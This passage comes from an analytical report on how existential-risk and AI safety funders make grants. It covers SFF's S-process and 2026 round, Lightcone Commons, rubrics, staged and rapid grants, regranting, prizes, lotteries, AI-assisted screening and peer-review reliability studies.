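Both rules still leave some reason to be dishonest. If the smaller funder pretended not to want A, the larger one would pay for all of it, and the smaller one would have $0.5 million more to spend on something else. Mowshowitz says people could game the process somewhat, but that it would be obvious to the others. That claim is more plausible for a dozen people who read one another's notes than for a platform with many new funders.

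### What Lightcone Commons changed

Lightcone Commons, which Habryka announced in July 2026, keeps the core of the S-process but opens it to more funders. A funder can bring its own evaluators, rely on the existing ones or choose projects directly. Habryka suggests that donors spend about 10 hours if they need to work out which evaluators to trust, and about 50 if they want to choose every grant. Funders can withdraw until the end of the round. At that stage, if one changes its budget or choices, the others can respond, and the round ends only when all approve. A funder that then doesn't pay within two months can't take part again.

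Most of the other changes reduce the work. SFF asks its evaluators to skim every application in the round, whereas Mowshowitz plans to ignore applications to Lightcone Commons that fall outside his main interests. Lightcone Commons drops compulsory meetings, separate tracks and special treatment for matching pledges, in which a funder promises to match other people's donations. Applications no longer need an earlier speculation grant to get equal consideration.

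Specialisation should help unusual proposals in fields that at least one evaluator knows well, but a proposal outside everyone's interests may get no close reading. Specialisation also makes it easier to miss a danger that only someone from another field would notice. On Lightcone Commons, evaluators and funders can comment on a grant that another funder wants to make, and the default settings encourage them to share their views, but they can't block it.

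Evaluators earn 2% of the money that funders direct through them, so one who attracts $3 million receives $60,000. The fee pays them for work that can easily take more hours than expected. It also rewards them for winning funders' trust, whether or not the grants turn out well, and gives them some reason to argue for spending more in the current round.

The first round's results, including the list of grantees and the final total, were still unpublished on 1 November 2026, about a week after the expected date. On the same day Manifold Markets, a prediction market company, said that funders on Manifund had decided to give it $275,000. The round therefore seems to have reached decisions, but one grant is almost no evidence of whether the new rules favour different projects.

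Even a full list would be only a partial second opinion on SFF's choices, because Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz helped fund both systems and Mowshowitz evaluated for both in 2026. So a project that fails in both has not necessarily failed two independent tests.

### The Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2026 round

SFF recommended $63.13 million across 115 grants in its 2026 main round, more than double the top of its $14 million to $28 million estimate. Tallinn supplied $34.10 million and Moskovitz $29.03 million. Manifund describes the round as SFF's first with more than one funder, but *The Survival and Flourishing Fund grant applications open* (2021) announced a round that Tallinn and Jed McCaleb were to fund late that year.

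The amounts directed through the Survival and Flourishing Fund's three tracks differed from its plan. The fund had expected the six Main Track evaluators to direct $10 million to $20 million, and the Freedom and Fairness Tracks, with three evaluators each, to direct $2 million to $4 million per track.

| Source of the recommendation | Estimate for 2026 | Recommended |
|---|---|---|
| Main Track | $10M–$20M | $13.49M |
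| Freedom Track | $2M–$4M | $31.22M |
| Fairness Track | $2M–$4M | $8.02M |
| Synthetic Mean Recommender | no separate estimate | $10.40M |

The 2025 results suggest that each track's total mainly reflects how much the funders trusted its evaluators, so the Freedom Track's total need not indicate a sudden enthusiasm for civil liberties. Evaluators in every track could support any eligible application. In 2025 the Freedom Track's evaluators directed $13.99 million, also far above an estimate of $2 million to $4 million, while applications aimed only at freedom received $1.11 million. If the planned numbers held in 2026, three of the twelve evaluators directed almost half the money. The funders chose to rely on them, but the final list reflects fewer points of view than the number of evaluators suggests.

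The evaluators were also short of time. *SFF is very suboptimal* says SFF told them to expect 30 hours of work, which proved far too little. For one task, they had an hour to glance at 150 to 200 applications, about 20 seconds each, and score their interest in each from 0 to 4. The author thinks he read no application in full. Survival and Flourishing Corp., which runs the process, replied that evaluators had to form opinions on only 50 of the roughly 200 proposals. It added that they could divide up the detailed work, although there were about 80 more proposals to skim than the year before.

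Mowshowitz thought these criticisms were valid and said nobody could keep so many applications in mind at once. He still viewed SFF positively overall, and he reported better tools and much better projects than in earlier rounds.

A more basic problem is that an evaluator's curves may not express what the evaluator believes. The critique describes one evaluator whose curves all fell to zero by $1.7 million, which implied that no applicant could use more than that. After the author objected, the evaluator extended some of them. An evaluator who suspected that the example was about him replied that the figure had made more sense in context, but endorsed the critique as a whole. The author also expected several evaluators to leave the matching-pledge settings at their defaults because they did not understand them. The software uses these inputs exactly as entered, so the final figures look more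 precise than the opinions behind them.

Even so, the critic guessed that SFF's grants probably achieve more than half of what a better system could with the same budget. He also credited the S-process with keeping the funders in control, since they can compare several evaluators instead of leaving everything to one foundation.

In 2026, the company running the process held back some of the applications that evaluators had recommended. This made the company another decision-maker and limited what evaluators could do with their budgets. Its chief executive, Ethan Ashkie, said in remarks quoted by Manifund that the process had caused confusion, delays and a backlash from some evaluators. The critique, written before the results, describes confusing eligibility rules that were partly meant to stop advocacy projects from taking a large share of the money.

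The company consulted a panel of nine outside organisations on disputed grants. The panel had no formal power, but earlier messages had added to the confusion by wrongly describing it as able to approve or veto grants. Asking for outside opinions is a reasonable response to the unilateralist's curse, especially where a project might do harm. But SFF had recommended grants in 2025 to three of the four organisations named as members, the Center for AI Safety, FAR AI and the Foundation for American Innovation. Groups that compete for the same money may know the most about a proposal and may also have an interest in its failure.

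How much money the stopped applications would have received is not public. The $63.13 million is what remained after the company's decisions and some later corrections, so it does not show exactly what the evaluators wanted. Outsiders also cannot tell whether the company prevented harmful grants or merely controversial ones.

### The dispute over scoring rubrics

The former head of the Center for AI Policy thinks the problem starts before judgements are combined, with how evaluators form them. In June 2025 he argued that AI safety funders apply no formal criteria to most AI governance proposals. He wanted them to publish rubrics listing the qualities they look for and the points each one earns.

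He had used such rubrics for five years while running grant rounds for homelessness services in about 30 American counties. A rehousing programme could earn up to eight points for providing as many apartments as it had promised, and up to three for enrolling clients in health insurance. Independent judges rated the qualities that couldn't be counted, and the organisers averaged the ratings. Applicants could see the final scores and work out why they had won or lost.

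His claim is too strong if it means the funders had no criteria. Open Philanthropy had published six considerations for its AI governance grants, including the theory of change, the applicant's track record and cost-effectiveness. Longview said it attached quantitative predictions to the grants it recommended, and the Long-Term Future Fund gave proposals numerical scores. He acknowledged all of this, but replied that applicants still could not tell from it how a funder weighed one quality against another, or what would earn a high score. The rejections he received support this narrower point. Open Philanthropy praised his group's policy ideas and gave some reasons for doubt, but included no scores or benchmarks in its letter, and the Long-Term Future Fund sent a standard rejection.

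He sent a draft to the five largest institutional funders a week before publishing it. Several people corrected details, and some of the replies he reported defended informal judgement. One Long-Term Future Fund manager wrongly said that no functional fund anywhere had formal criteria; several foundations publish theirs. The manager's better argument was that the fund deliberately chose people with different principles. A single rubric could remove some of that variety.

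Another manager at the fund once suggested comparing projects by "micro-dooms", or one-in-a-million reductions in the chance of catastrophe. By 2025 this manager thought the estimates were so hard to get right that evaluators mostly had to rely on qualitative guesses. The critic answered that even a rough order of magnitude would be better than no number. That is true only if the guess contains some information. If two evaluators could rate the same fellowship at 1 and 1,000 micro-dooms, writing the figures down would show that they disagree but wouldn't resolve the disagreement.

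A third objection was that applicants would pursue points rather than useful work. If a funder rewarded meetings with congressional staff, an advocacy group could arrange hundreds of useless ones. The critic proposed adding points for the quality of the meetings, and noted that food inspectors use checklists without ruining restaurants. But nobody has shown how much a congressional meeting reduces existential risk, whereas washing dishes makes food safer. The critic himself argued that grantmakers get very little feedback on which governance projects succeed. This lack of feedback also makes it hard to know how many points each activity deserves.

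A rubric could also hurt unusual projects. If five of 20 points depend on track record, a newcomer with a good idea still starts at a disadvantage. The critic would make the rubric less rigid by letting evaluators overrule the total if they explained why in writing. He had a personal stake, since he lost his organisation after the refusals, but that doesn't make his account of the letters less accurate.

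The best reasons for using a rubric hold even if nobody knows the right weights. If evaluators score each quality separately before they talk, their errors are more likely to be independent, so averaging removes more of them. The scores also show whether two people disagree about the applicant, the plan or the size of the problem. Evaluators could use the scores this way and still let a specialist back a project with a low total.

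The critic estimated that designing and explaining rubrics would cost about half a per cent of a large funder's grants, or at least $600,000 a year for Open Philanthropy's AI governance work. It would cost far less for funders to choose the main reason for each refusal from a short list. If an applicant could show that the last funder had run out of time, or could not pay for lobbying, the next funder would be less likely to assume that the project was bad.

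## Funding with less prediction

Scores and panels can improve a forecast only to a limited extent when nobody knows how a project will turn out. A funder can also limit the losses from its mistakes, postpone part of the decision until it has some work to review, or stop spending time on distinctions its reviewers can't make.

### Small, fast grants

BlueDot Impact had made 1,276 grants totalling $9.15 million by 1 November 2026, according to Manifund, and it decides on the smallest in about five days. BlueDot's *We've given out $50,000 in Rapid Grants* reports that the programme's first 77 grants averaged about $650 and went mostly to people on its courses who needed computing power or paid access to AI models. Some of the most useful grants had paid for other things, so BlueDot widened the programme and began treating the grants as small bets on people. Staff still look for work already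 under way, a specific cost that is holding it up, and a reason to think the work matters. They can check the first two quickly, and only the last needs much judgement.

By the earlier calculation, further investigation of an average-sized Rapid Grant proposal is worth at most about $380, or a few hours of a professional's time, if the proposal is exactly at the funding bar.

Larger grants still account for most of BlueDot's money. BlueDot Impact's *Grants* lists running totals of $4.3 million across 1,359 Rapid Grants and $5.3 million across 84 Career Transition Grants, which help people move into the field full-time. These totals are higher than Manifund's. The career grants average about $63,000, and BlueDot decides on them in about 12 days.

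Evaluating small grants can take a lot of staff time. In 2017, staff at the Centre for Effective Altruism's EA Grants programme rejected 413 of 722 applications on a first reading, scored the rest with the names removed, and interviewed 63 candidates, most of them in three ten-minute conversations. They funded 22, at an average of about £16,800. The Centre estimated that the work had taken about 740 staff hours and would take another 100, which comes to about 38 hours per grant. At that rate, BlueDot's 1,276 grants would have taken 24 people a full year.

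The centre estimated that it distributed £600 per staff hour, compared with roughly £20,000 at Open Philanthropy. Much of the time went into setting up the programme, so a second round should have needed fewer staff hours. The centre also thought that about a quarter of the projects would not have happened without its grants, and that the others would have received less time.

Keeping a grant small limits how much money the funder can waste, but not how much harm the project can do. A few thousand dollars is enough to publish something dangerous or embarrass a whole field, so even a five-day process needs a check for harm.

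### Staged grants

The Centre for Effective Altruism also held back £130,000 of its £500,000 budget to give later to grantees who performed well. Holding money back lets a funder see some of the work before deciding who gets the rest.

Suppose a team asks for $500,000. If the project succeeds, it will do as much good as $1.5 million spent at the funding bar, and if it fails it will do none. The funder puts the chance of success at 40%. Paying the full amount at once has an expected value of $600,000, which is $100,000 more than spending the money at the bar.

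The funder could instead pay $50,000 now and the other $450,000 only if the first stage goes well. Suppose the first stage goes well for 80% of the teams that would eventually succeed and 20% of those that would fail. The funder then pays the second part 44% of the time and expects to spend $248,000 in all. The project succeeds 32% of the time, for an expected value of $480,000, so the expected gain rises to $232,000. Compared with paying at once, staging saves $216,000 on projects that would have failed and loses $84,000 by stopping some that would have succeeded.

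The review between stages also takes time, and a late success may be worth less. In this example, staging has no advantage if the delay reduces a successful project's value by 27.5%. The table gives the expected gain or loss for three initial chances of success.

| Chance of success | $500,000 at once | Staged, delay costs nothing | Staged, delay costs 10% of the value | Staged, delay costs 30% of the value |
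|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | −$200,000 | +$46,000 | +$22,000 | −$26,000 |
| 40% | +$100,000 | +$232,000 | +$184,000 | +$88,000 |
| 80% | +$700,000 | +$604,000 | +$508,000 | +$316,000 |

Staging is most useful for doubtful projects. At a 20% chance of success, the funder should refuse to pay $500,000 at once, but the first $50,000 is worth risking if the delay does little harm. At 80%, staging is worse than paying the full amount at once, even when the delay does no harm, because misleading first-stage results lead the funder to stop funding too many good teams.

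A delay could easily reduce the value by 30% if the project has to influence a vote in the spring, or if its founders have other job offers. Some people won't leave a secure job for a $50,000 first stage, so the funder never learns whether the full project would have worked. A funder can shorten the delay by agreeing in advance on the conditions for the second payment and starting its review before the first payment runs out.

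Assuming that the first stage is right 80% of the time is optimistic for existential-risk work, because early results usually test only the first step or two of a theory of change, as with the policy fellowship. A precise milestone doesn't solve this. FutureSearch's *AI Safety Grant Donor Forecasts* (2026) estimate how likely a grantee is to reach a set outcome at different levels of funding. For Palisade, a group that studies dangerous behaviour in AI systems, the outcome is that two separate documents from Congress or government agencies cite its new findings. Anyone can check whether that has happened, but a team paid to reach it might spend its time seeking citations.

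Coefficient Giving funds groups in stages on a much larger scale. Its Project Tailwind, which opened in September 2026 to founders of new AI safety organisations, offers $200,000 to $2 million at first, then $2 million to $20 million, and finally $20 million to more than $200 million for groups ready to expand.

Different funders can also pay for different stages of a project. The research group Timaeus started as a planned six-month project with $143,000 from Manifund's regrantors in August 2023. The Survival and Flourishing Fund gave it $455,000 later that year, and Coefficient gave it $3.5 million in 2025. It then merged into Resolution, which received $160 million from Coefficient. Each funder had more evidence than the one before, but the first had to decide with very little.

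### Delegated budgets

A funder can leave those early decisions to people who are closer to the work. The largest test of this was the FTX Future Fund's regranting programme. According to *The Future Fund's Regranting Program* (2022), staff would screen the regrantors' choices mainly for possible harm, conflicts of interest and compliance with charity rules, and leave almost everything else to them. Unspent budgets would expire after six months.

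By mid-June 2022 the Future Fund had set aside more than $100 million for over 100 regrantors, who had made 168 grants and investments worth about $31 million. According to the fund's first public update, staff usually approved a grant within 72 hours and spent less than half as much time per dollar as they did on the fund's open call. One regrantor read a law student's paper on the Biological Weapons Convention and recommended paying the student to work on biosecurity policy. Staff approved the grant within 24 hours, so the student could accept it before an offer from a law firm expired.

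More than half of the regrantors had made no grants by then, and 11 large grants accounted for $23 million of the $31 million. Staff thought most of the grants went to opportunities they would not otherwise have known about. But they would probably have been happy to make about 80% of the grants, by value, without deferring much to the regrantor. So the programme seems to have helped more with finding projects than with backing ideas staff would have rejected.

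The fund planned to review the quality of its grants more systematically after October. In November, FTX collapsed and the fund's staff resigned, saying that the fund looked unable to honour many grants it had committed to (Fortune, *Team behind Sam Bankman-Fried charity FTX Future Fund have quit*, 2022). ABI (2023), summarising a Reuters investigation, described researchers who never received promised money and others who were trying to repay grants before anyone ordered them to. Protos' *FTX-funded charity Effective Ventures agrees to return donations* reported that the charity would repay about $26.8 million under a settlement.

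For other American grantees, the deadline for the bankruptcy estate to file claims was November 2024, according to *The FTX bankruptcy statute of limitations has expired*. A grantee in New Zealand replied that foreign law might allow claims for longer. FTX's failure is little evidence of how well regrantors choose grants, but it does show a weakness in the arrangement. The fund spread its decisions among more than 100 people, but all their budgets depended on one source of money.

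Manifund has run a smaller version since 2023. Its *Where regrantors give* counts 22 regrantors and 331 grants worth $5.1 million, an average of about $15,000. The money can reach a grantee less than a week after the regrantor recommends it, when necessary. In Manifund's *Regranting in 2026* (2026), the main argument for part-time regrantors is that many people's first $100,000 of grants will do more good than a professional's last $100,000. Most people with good contacts know of a few projects that nobody else has noticed. The argument gets weaker as budgets grow, because a regrantor who has funded those few projects has to look for others.

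Regrantors sometimes fund well-known groups that other funders could easily have found. In the 2025 programme, five of them gave Forethought, a research group, a combined $365,000, about 18% of all the money they granted. By contrast, a single regrantor gave $150,000 to Lyptus Research, an early-stage group in Sydney. Personal knowledge makes grants like the one to Lyptus possible, but it also favours applicants who know a regrantor.

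The Survival and Flourishing Fund's speculation grants program also rewards grantmakers for good choices. Each grantmaker's budget rises or falls according to how the S-process later values the projects they supported (*SFF's Speculation Grants Program*). The combined budget has grown from $4 million to about $20 million. Most organisations get their money within a month of approval, while a full round takes six to eight months.

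This gives the people making speculation grants feedback far sooner than the projects' results could, but the feedback is another set of opinions. Someone who wants a bigger budget has an incentive to support projects that the S-process evaluators will like, even if a more unusual one would do more good. Fast grants can also be made before relevant information arrives. The grantee whose recommendation the fund withdrew in October 2026 had already received a speculation grant.

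Lightcone Commons has a similar arrangement, in which a few people can make immediate grants and get the money back from whatever the project receives in the next round. A commenter under Manifund's *When you donate can matter more than where* (2026) suggested extending this to any small donor. If the donor gave a project $50,000 and Coefficient later gave it $500,000, the project would return $50,000 to the donor. A donor with $1 million who got back half of every round of grants could eventually make $2 million of grants. Some donors avoid projects they expect Coefficient to fund, because their own money would make less difference. Repayment would encourage them to fund those projects early, but would also leave less money with donors who back projects that large funders dislike.

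### Payment for results

Repaying an early donor is a simple form of paying for results. Impact certificates take the idea further by letting an early backer buy a share of the credit for a project's good effects. If the project does well, a later funder buys that share for more than the backer paid.

Manifund uses Timaeus as an example of what such a share might be worth. It gives Timaeus 20% of the credit for Resolution's $160 million grant, or $32 million. Timaeus raised about $600,000 in 2023, so its backers that year would have made 53 times their money, and the $143,000 from Manifund's regrantors would have become $7.6 million. Manifund points out that this is more than the $5.2 million its regrantors had given in total.

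That comparison assumes Timaeus deserves 20% of the credit. If it deserves less than about 14%, the share would be worth less than $5.2 million. More seriously, the calculation treats a large grant as a result. Coefficient gave Resolution the $160 million because of what it expected the organisation to do, so a certificate sold at that price would still depend on a prediction.

Retroactive prizes require less prediction because funders award them for finished work. The Corrigibility Research Fund supports research on AI systems that let people correct them or shut them down. *Announcing the Corrigibility Research Fund* (2026) promised more than $100,000 in prizes for work done during 2026, and researchers did not have to apply. The fund awarded $27,000 in July and $48,000 at the end of September, and hopes to award more than $60,000 in December.

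The fund also makes ordinary grants. According to *Corrigibility Research Fund Grantees Round 1*, its only manager, who was new to grantmaking, read more than 100 applications requesting about $2.5 million and could fund eight of them, for a total of $132,000. The manager thought many more deserved money. With a prize, the manager can read the finished paper instead of guessing whether the applicant will write it.

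The researcher bears the risk until the funder pays the prize. Suppose three months of work costs a researcher $8,000 in living expenses, and the result has a 30% chance of winning $20,000. The expected prize is $6,000, which doesn't cover the expenses. At a 50% chance, the expected prize is $10,000, which does, but the researcher still has a 50% chance of losing $8,000. People with savings or a salary can take that risk more easily than a student can.

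An investor could pay the $8,000 in return for any prize money and spread the risk over many researchers. The investor would then have to predict whose work is likely to win, which is the grantmaker's usual problem. This may still be an improvement if the investor knows more than the funder, or is at least risking their own money.

Prizes can also encourage harmful work. Suppose a project has a 30% chance of doing a lot of good and a 30% chance of doing as much harm. A grantmaker who saw both possibilities would value the project at zero. A researcher hoping for a prize has no financial reason to care about the possible harm, because a harmful result pays the same as a useless one.

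Judges may disagree about which results were harmful even after the work is finished. In the comments under the fund's announcement, one critic argued that working publicly on corrigibility does much more harm than good. The manager replied that some of the prize money had already gone to a critic of corrigibility. Rewarding a critic was fair-minded, but the outcome still depends on the judges' opinions.

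The Survival and Flourishing Fund offers a prize of $5 million to $20 million for starting supervised inspections between leading AI laboratories to look for security weaknesses before new systems are released. People planning an inspection take less risk because they can ask in advance whether it would qualify, and the fund will consider grants to help with it. The fund could pay for the preparation with a grant and hold back most of the money until the inspection happens.

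### Partial lotteries

Reviewers sometimes cannot tell which proposals are better, even with more reading. In a partial lottery, the funder accepts the clearly best proposals, rejects the clearly weak ones, and draws lots among those in between. Since 2013, the Health Research Council of New Zealand has awarded its Explorer Grants at random among proposals that assessors judge unconventional and workable. The British Academy began a trial of random selection for its small research grants in 2022.

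Whether a funder should choose among borderline proposals by lottery depends on how well reviewers can rank them. Suppose 40 such proposals are competing for ten grants of $30,000, and half would produce 2 units of value per dollar while the other half would produce 1. A lottery would fund five of each on average. If 60% of the reviewers' picks came from the better half, ranking would add 30,000 units, worth $30,000 to a funder whose bar is 1 unit per dollar. If ranking took three hours per proposal at $100 an hour, it would cost $12,000 and be worth doing. If only 52% of the picks came from the better half, ranking would add about $6,000 of value, less than it cost, and the funder should draw lots.

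A lottery also lets a funder learn later whether its grants made a difference, because the winners and losers differ only by chance. Science funders can at least count papers and careers, but existential-risk funders would struggle to measure what matters most. The Future Fund used the same principle when it partly randomised who received a regranting budget and who could only recommend grants.

The main objection for existential-risk funders is that a draw is as likely to fund a harmful project as a good one. If two of the 40 proposals were harmful, the chance that at least one of them won a grant would be 44%. The funder would have to remove dangerous proposals before the draw, and people often disagree about which those are. A lottery is safer for conference travel or introductory courses than for research whose results others could misuse. People could also raise their chances by sending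 in several passable applications, so the funder would need to limit how many each person can enter.

### Screening with AI

AI could also reduce the time people spend ranking proposals. Stanford Impact Labs receives more than 70 initial proposals a year and narrows them to about 15 before specialists look at them. In the test described earlier, its AI system matched its generalist reviewers. Several AI agents wrote background analyses of each proposal, including reviews of earlier research. Another agent then made more than 1,000 comparisons between pairs of proposals, each time choosing the stronger one and explaining why. The system turned the results into a ranking using the method used to rate chess players.

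The AI's shortlist differed slightly from the generalists'. In the 2025–26 round, staff at Stanford ran their usual process, then gave the AI reports to the people making the final shortlist. The reports contained points that human reviewers had missed about borderline proposals, and helped staff choose better specialists for the next stage. This is modest evidence that AI can add information, but it doesn't show that the final choices were better.

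MIT Solve, which supports social entrepreneurs, tested a system based on GPT-4, an older language model, with reviewers of varying experience. In *The Future of Grant-Making*, Wagh and Hanna report that the system was most reliable at checking basic eligibility and fit with the funder's priorities. It helped inexperienced reviewers decide more consistently, while experienced reviewers used it more selectively. It did not significantly speed up the review of individual applications. Wagh and Hanna give no sample size or effect sizes.

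More consistent decisions are not necessarily more accurate. If five reviewers make unrelated errors, averaging their scores cuts the error variance to a fifth of a single reviewer's. If they all read the same AI report and the correlation between their errors rises to 0.5, averaging cuts it only to three-fifths, and two independent reviewers would do better.

The danger of repeating past choices is greatest for the unusual proposals that existential-risk funders most worry about missing. If a funder has never paid for a certain kind of project, its record has no successes of that kind that could correct the system.

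AI screening is easier to justify for narrow questions. Project Tailwind automatically filters out submissions unrelated to catastrophic risks from AI. It also filters out submissions that appear to be AI-generated, which is harder to defend because AI use is a poor sign that a project is weak.

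## Checking whether evaluators choose well

Stanford compared its AI system's shortlist with its reviewers' choices, but matching the reviewers is only useful if they choose well. An evaluator can err by funding a poor project or by refusing a good one. The funder usually finds out when it has funded a poor project, because the paper never appears or the organisation closes, but it rarely finds out that it refused a good one, because a refused team has no reason to report back.

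Evaluators may have to defend a failed grant to colleagues and donors, but they seldom have to defend a refusal. An evaluator who learns only from failed grants will become more cautious over time, even if the refusals do more damage.

### Agreement between reviewers

Science agencies handle far more proposals than existential-risk funders, and researchers have studied the agencies' decisions for decades. The simplest check is to give the same proposal to several reviewers and compare their scores.

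*Studying NIH Grant Peer Review* (Carnes and Pier, 2017) describes an experiment in which 43 reviewers assessed 25 NIH applications in a close copy of the agency's own process. Agreement was measured on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. Agreement among individual reviewers was 0.08. After the panels discussed the applications, agreement within panels rose to 0.67, but agreement between panels was −0.05, so discussion had not made different panels any more likely to reach the same view.

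A 2018 analysis of the same 25 applications, based on 83 ratings, estimated agreement between individual reviewers at zero, with a 95% confidence interval extending up to 0.14. Other writers have since cited that result as evidence that peer review is completely arbitrary. Erosheva, Martinková and Lee (2021), in *When zero may not be zero*, object that NIH had already funded all 25 applications, so the reviewers were trying to distinguish among good proposals.

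A made-up example shows how much this matters. Suppose the true quality of proposals in a pool has a variance of 3, and each reviewer's errors have a variance of 7. Reliability, the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between proposals, is then 0.3. Among the best 18% of proposals, roughly the range that the 25 came from, the variance in quality is only about 0.6. The reviewers are as accurate as before, so their errors still have a variance of 7, and reliability drops to about 0.08.

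Erosheva and colleagues then used scores for proposals of every quality, from 2,076 NIH applications and 72 that the American Institute of Biological Sciences had reviewed. Reliability was above 0.6 in both sets. But a narrow range of quality is probably not the whole explanation for low agreement, because 412 scientists also agreed little about the merit of 48 NIH proposals, half of which the agency had turned down.

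Reviewers agree more often about weak applications than about strong ones. *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding* applies a hypothetical funding cut-off to the scores of pairs of reviewers. The pairs reached the same funding decision on 81–82% of the poorer applications but only 33–35% of the top-scoring ones, and pairs with more expertise agreed no more often. Part of that gap results from the test itself, because the top-scoring applications all lie fairly close to the cut-off.

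In *Why do reviewers disagree?*, Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2026) examined 134,991 reviews at four Norwegian funders and found average reliabilities between 0.50 and 0.65. Reviewers' lasting habits, such as always disagreeing with the rest, accounted for only 3.1% of the variation in disagreement. Most of the variation depended on the particular application or had no identifiable source, so a funder would gain little by replacing a few erratic reviewers. More reviewers would help, but many funders could not afford enough. Hesselberg and colleagues calculate that a funder would need between 6 and 15 reviewers per application to reach 0.75, a common standard for good reliability, if single reviewers were as reliable as earlier studies found.

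### Whether scores predict results

Reviewers can agree with one another and still be wrong, so the next check is to compare their scores with what the projects later produced. In 2015 two economists did this for 137,215 NIH grants funded between 1980 and 2008. A score one standard deviation worse, or about ten percentile points, was associated with 7% fewer publications and 15% fewer citations. These figures are adjusted for the applicant's publications, earlier grants, career stage and institution, so the reviewers had noticed something that was not on a CV. The same difference in score was associated with 22% fewer papers among the most-cited 0.1%.

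*NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity* (Fang, Bowen and Casadevall, 2016) reanalysed the 102,740 grants with percentile scores of 20 or better. NIH seldom funds proposals that score worse than this, so these are the ones its panels most need to rank. The scores explained about 1% of the variation in output. In a random pair with one grant from the more-cited half and one from the less-cited half, the more-cited grant would have the better score about 54% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Of the 1,987 grants with the best possible score, 17% produced no citations.

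The two analyses are compatible. The average grant in the full data led to 291 citations, so a 15% difference is about 43 citations, while the standard deviation across grants was 574. Scores can therefore track a real difference in average citations across thousands of grants but barely help predict which of two good proposals will do better. Restricting the data to the best scores makes prediction harder still, as it did for agreement. Even among these proposals, those scoring 2 or better earned significantly more citations than the rest. Fang and colleagues found little difference in outcomes from one score to the next between 3 and 20, and suggested that NIH could choose among its top 20% by lottery.

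About 1% of the funded grants had scores worse than 50. NIH staff had made exceptions to fund them, and they did better than expected from their scores. That is mildly encouraging for funders who let one informed person overrule a panel, although staff had presumably picked the most promising of the poorly scored proposals.

Both analyses cover only funded grants, so they can't count the good proposals that NIH refused. *Assessing quality of selection procedures* (Bartoš and Martinková, 2022) shows how to estimate that number from the reliability of a funder's final scores and the share of proposals it funds, both of which the funder can know. The method assumes that quality and errors both follow a bell curve. The table applies it to a funder that receives 100 proposals and makes ten grants.

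| Reliability of the final score | How many of the ten best get funded | Share of the 90 refusals that were mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 3.5 | 7% |
| 0.6 | 5.4 | 5% |
| 0.9 | 7.8 | 2% |

At a reliability of 0.6, which is respectable for peer review, the funder misses almost half of the ten best proposals, though it would reject many of those only narrowly. If it could fund 50 of the 100 instead, it would pick about 39 of the best 50.

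The true error rates are probably higher. The "best" proposals in this calculation are the ones that a very large number of similar reviewers would rank highest on average. If all the reviewers share a blind spot, their scores can be perfectly reliable and the funder will still choose badly.

### What carries over to existential-risk grants

An existential-risk funder can learn very little from the link between scores and citations. A widely cited paper may speed up dangerous research, and a private warning that changes a government's policy may never be published. Many scientists consider citations a poor measure of quality, but nobody has an outcome measure for these grants that is even that good.

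The findings about agreement are more useful, because they don't depend on how anyone measures success. They suggest that a funder can trust its reviewers more to reject clearly weak proposals than to rank those near the funding cutoff. They also give a committee reason to doubt its own consensus, since the NIH panels became more confident in views that other panels didn't share. A fund could test how repeatable its decisions are by sending the same 20 proposals to two groups that don't talk to each other.

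Existential-risk proposals probably vary more in quality than NIH proposals, because students and newcomers can apply alongside established groups. That should make the weakest ones easier to reject. But the field is small, and its evaluators often share friends, reading and assumptions about AI. They might agree more often than NIH reviewers do, and also make the same mistakes more often.

### What existential-risk funders have checked

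*2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees* (Sempere, 2021) is the most systematic outside review of a fund in this field. Sempere looked for public evidence of the results of the fund's November 2018 and April 2019 grants, at least two years after each was made. He left out five grants because of possible conflicts of interest and rated the other 23 against what he thought the fund could have expected.

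| Outcome | Grants | Money |
|---|---|---|
| More successful than expected | 6 | $178,500 |
| As successful as expected | 5 | $147,250 |
| Not as successful as hoped | 3 | $80,000 |
| Not successful | 3 | $110,000 |
| Very little information | 6 | $287,900 |

Eleven of the 23 grants, or 48%, did at least as well as expected. Another six had too little information to judge. The success rate would stay at 48% if all six failed and rise to 74% if they all succeeded. The missing information matters even more when grants are weighted by size, because those six received 36% of the money. Sempere contacted some of the grantees he could find little about and learned that several had produced work that was unpublished or hard to find.

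His ratings also measure success only in a limited sense. He rated Robert Miles's AI safety videos above expectations because their average audience had grown from about 20,000 views to 107,000, but he noted that nobody knew whether watching them led people to become researchers or donors. He rated a community centre in Moscow as successful as expected, largely because its organiser said the $50,000 grant had kept it open until it could support itself. Grantees who had already done similar work did noticeably better. That may be a reason to favour experience, or experienced people may just produce results that an outsider can find.

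Sempere kept most of the individual ratings private. He thought that a public verdict could hurt people who had taken a reasonable risk, and that his own judgements might be wrong. Some of the fund's managers saw the full version and found it useful.

ACX Grants relies on its grantees to report their own results. Astral Codex Ten's *ACX Grants 1-3 Year Updates* reports that six of the first 24 projects from the 2021 round had sent no new reply after three years, though many people said the request had gone to their spam folders. Silence did not reliably mean that a project had failed. Scott Alexander discovered that one project he had funded, which repeated psychology experiments, had been running for years without his noticing and had completed 11 replications.

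Even a full reply could be hard to judge. One grant supported a campaign in Seattle for approval voting, which lets voters back as many candidates as they like. The city council put a rival reform on the ballot, apparently hoping that neither would pass, and the rival narrowly won. Alexander could not say whether that made the grant a success. Another grant produced a published survey on whether the public accepts trials that deliberately infect volunteers. He thought the paper was good but could not tell whether it would make such trials more likely. Most ACX grants are unrelated to existential risk, and many have more visible results than AI safety grants do, so this is discouraging for AI safety funders.

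The Centre for Effective Altruism's review of EA Grants found that some grants had led people to start projects with good results, while others left too little information to judge. The reviewer also thought that some grants had created or deepened risks without much benefit. The reviewer gave no counts and said that more detail would take a lot of time, so donors could not tell how many grants the reviewer considered harmful.

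Giving What We Can, which encourages people to donate and recommends where, has tried to evaluate the funds. *Evaluation report — Longview's Emerging Challenges Fund* (Townsend, 2023) describes about ten researcher-days of work per organisation, including planning and internal discussion. The researchers saw some or all of the reasoning behind six of Longview's past grants or investigations. Only one of the cases they saw was a grant that Longview had considered thoroughly and then declined, so they could say almost nothing about whether Longview turns down grants it should fund.

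Townsend concluded that Longview had a solid process and recommended its fund. He found no clear reason to prefer either that fund or the Long-Term Future Fund, and Giving What We Can planned to split its own Risks and Resilience Fund equally between them. His conclusion rests mainly on how Longview made decisions, such as whether it set out a theory of change and talked to other funders, which is useful evidence about its competence but weak evidence about its results. Giving What We Can had also started the Longview fund and managed its publicity, a role it gave up partway through the evaluation.

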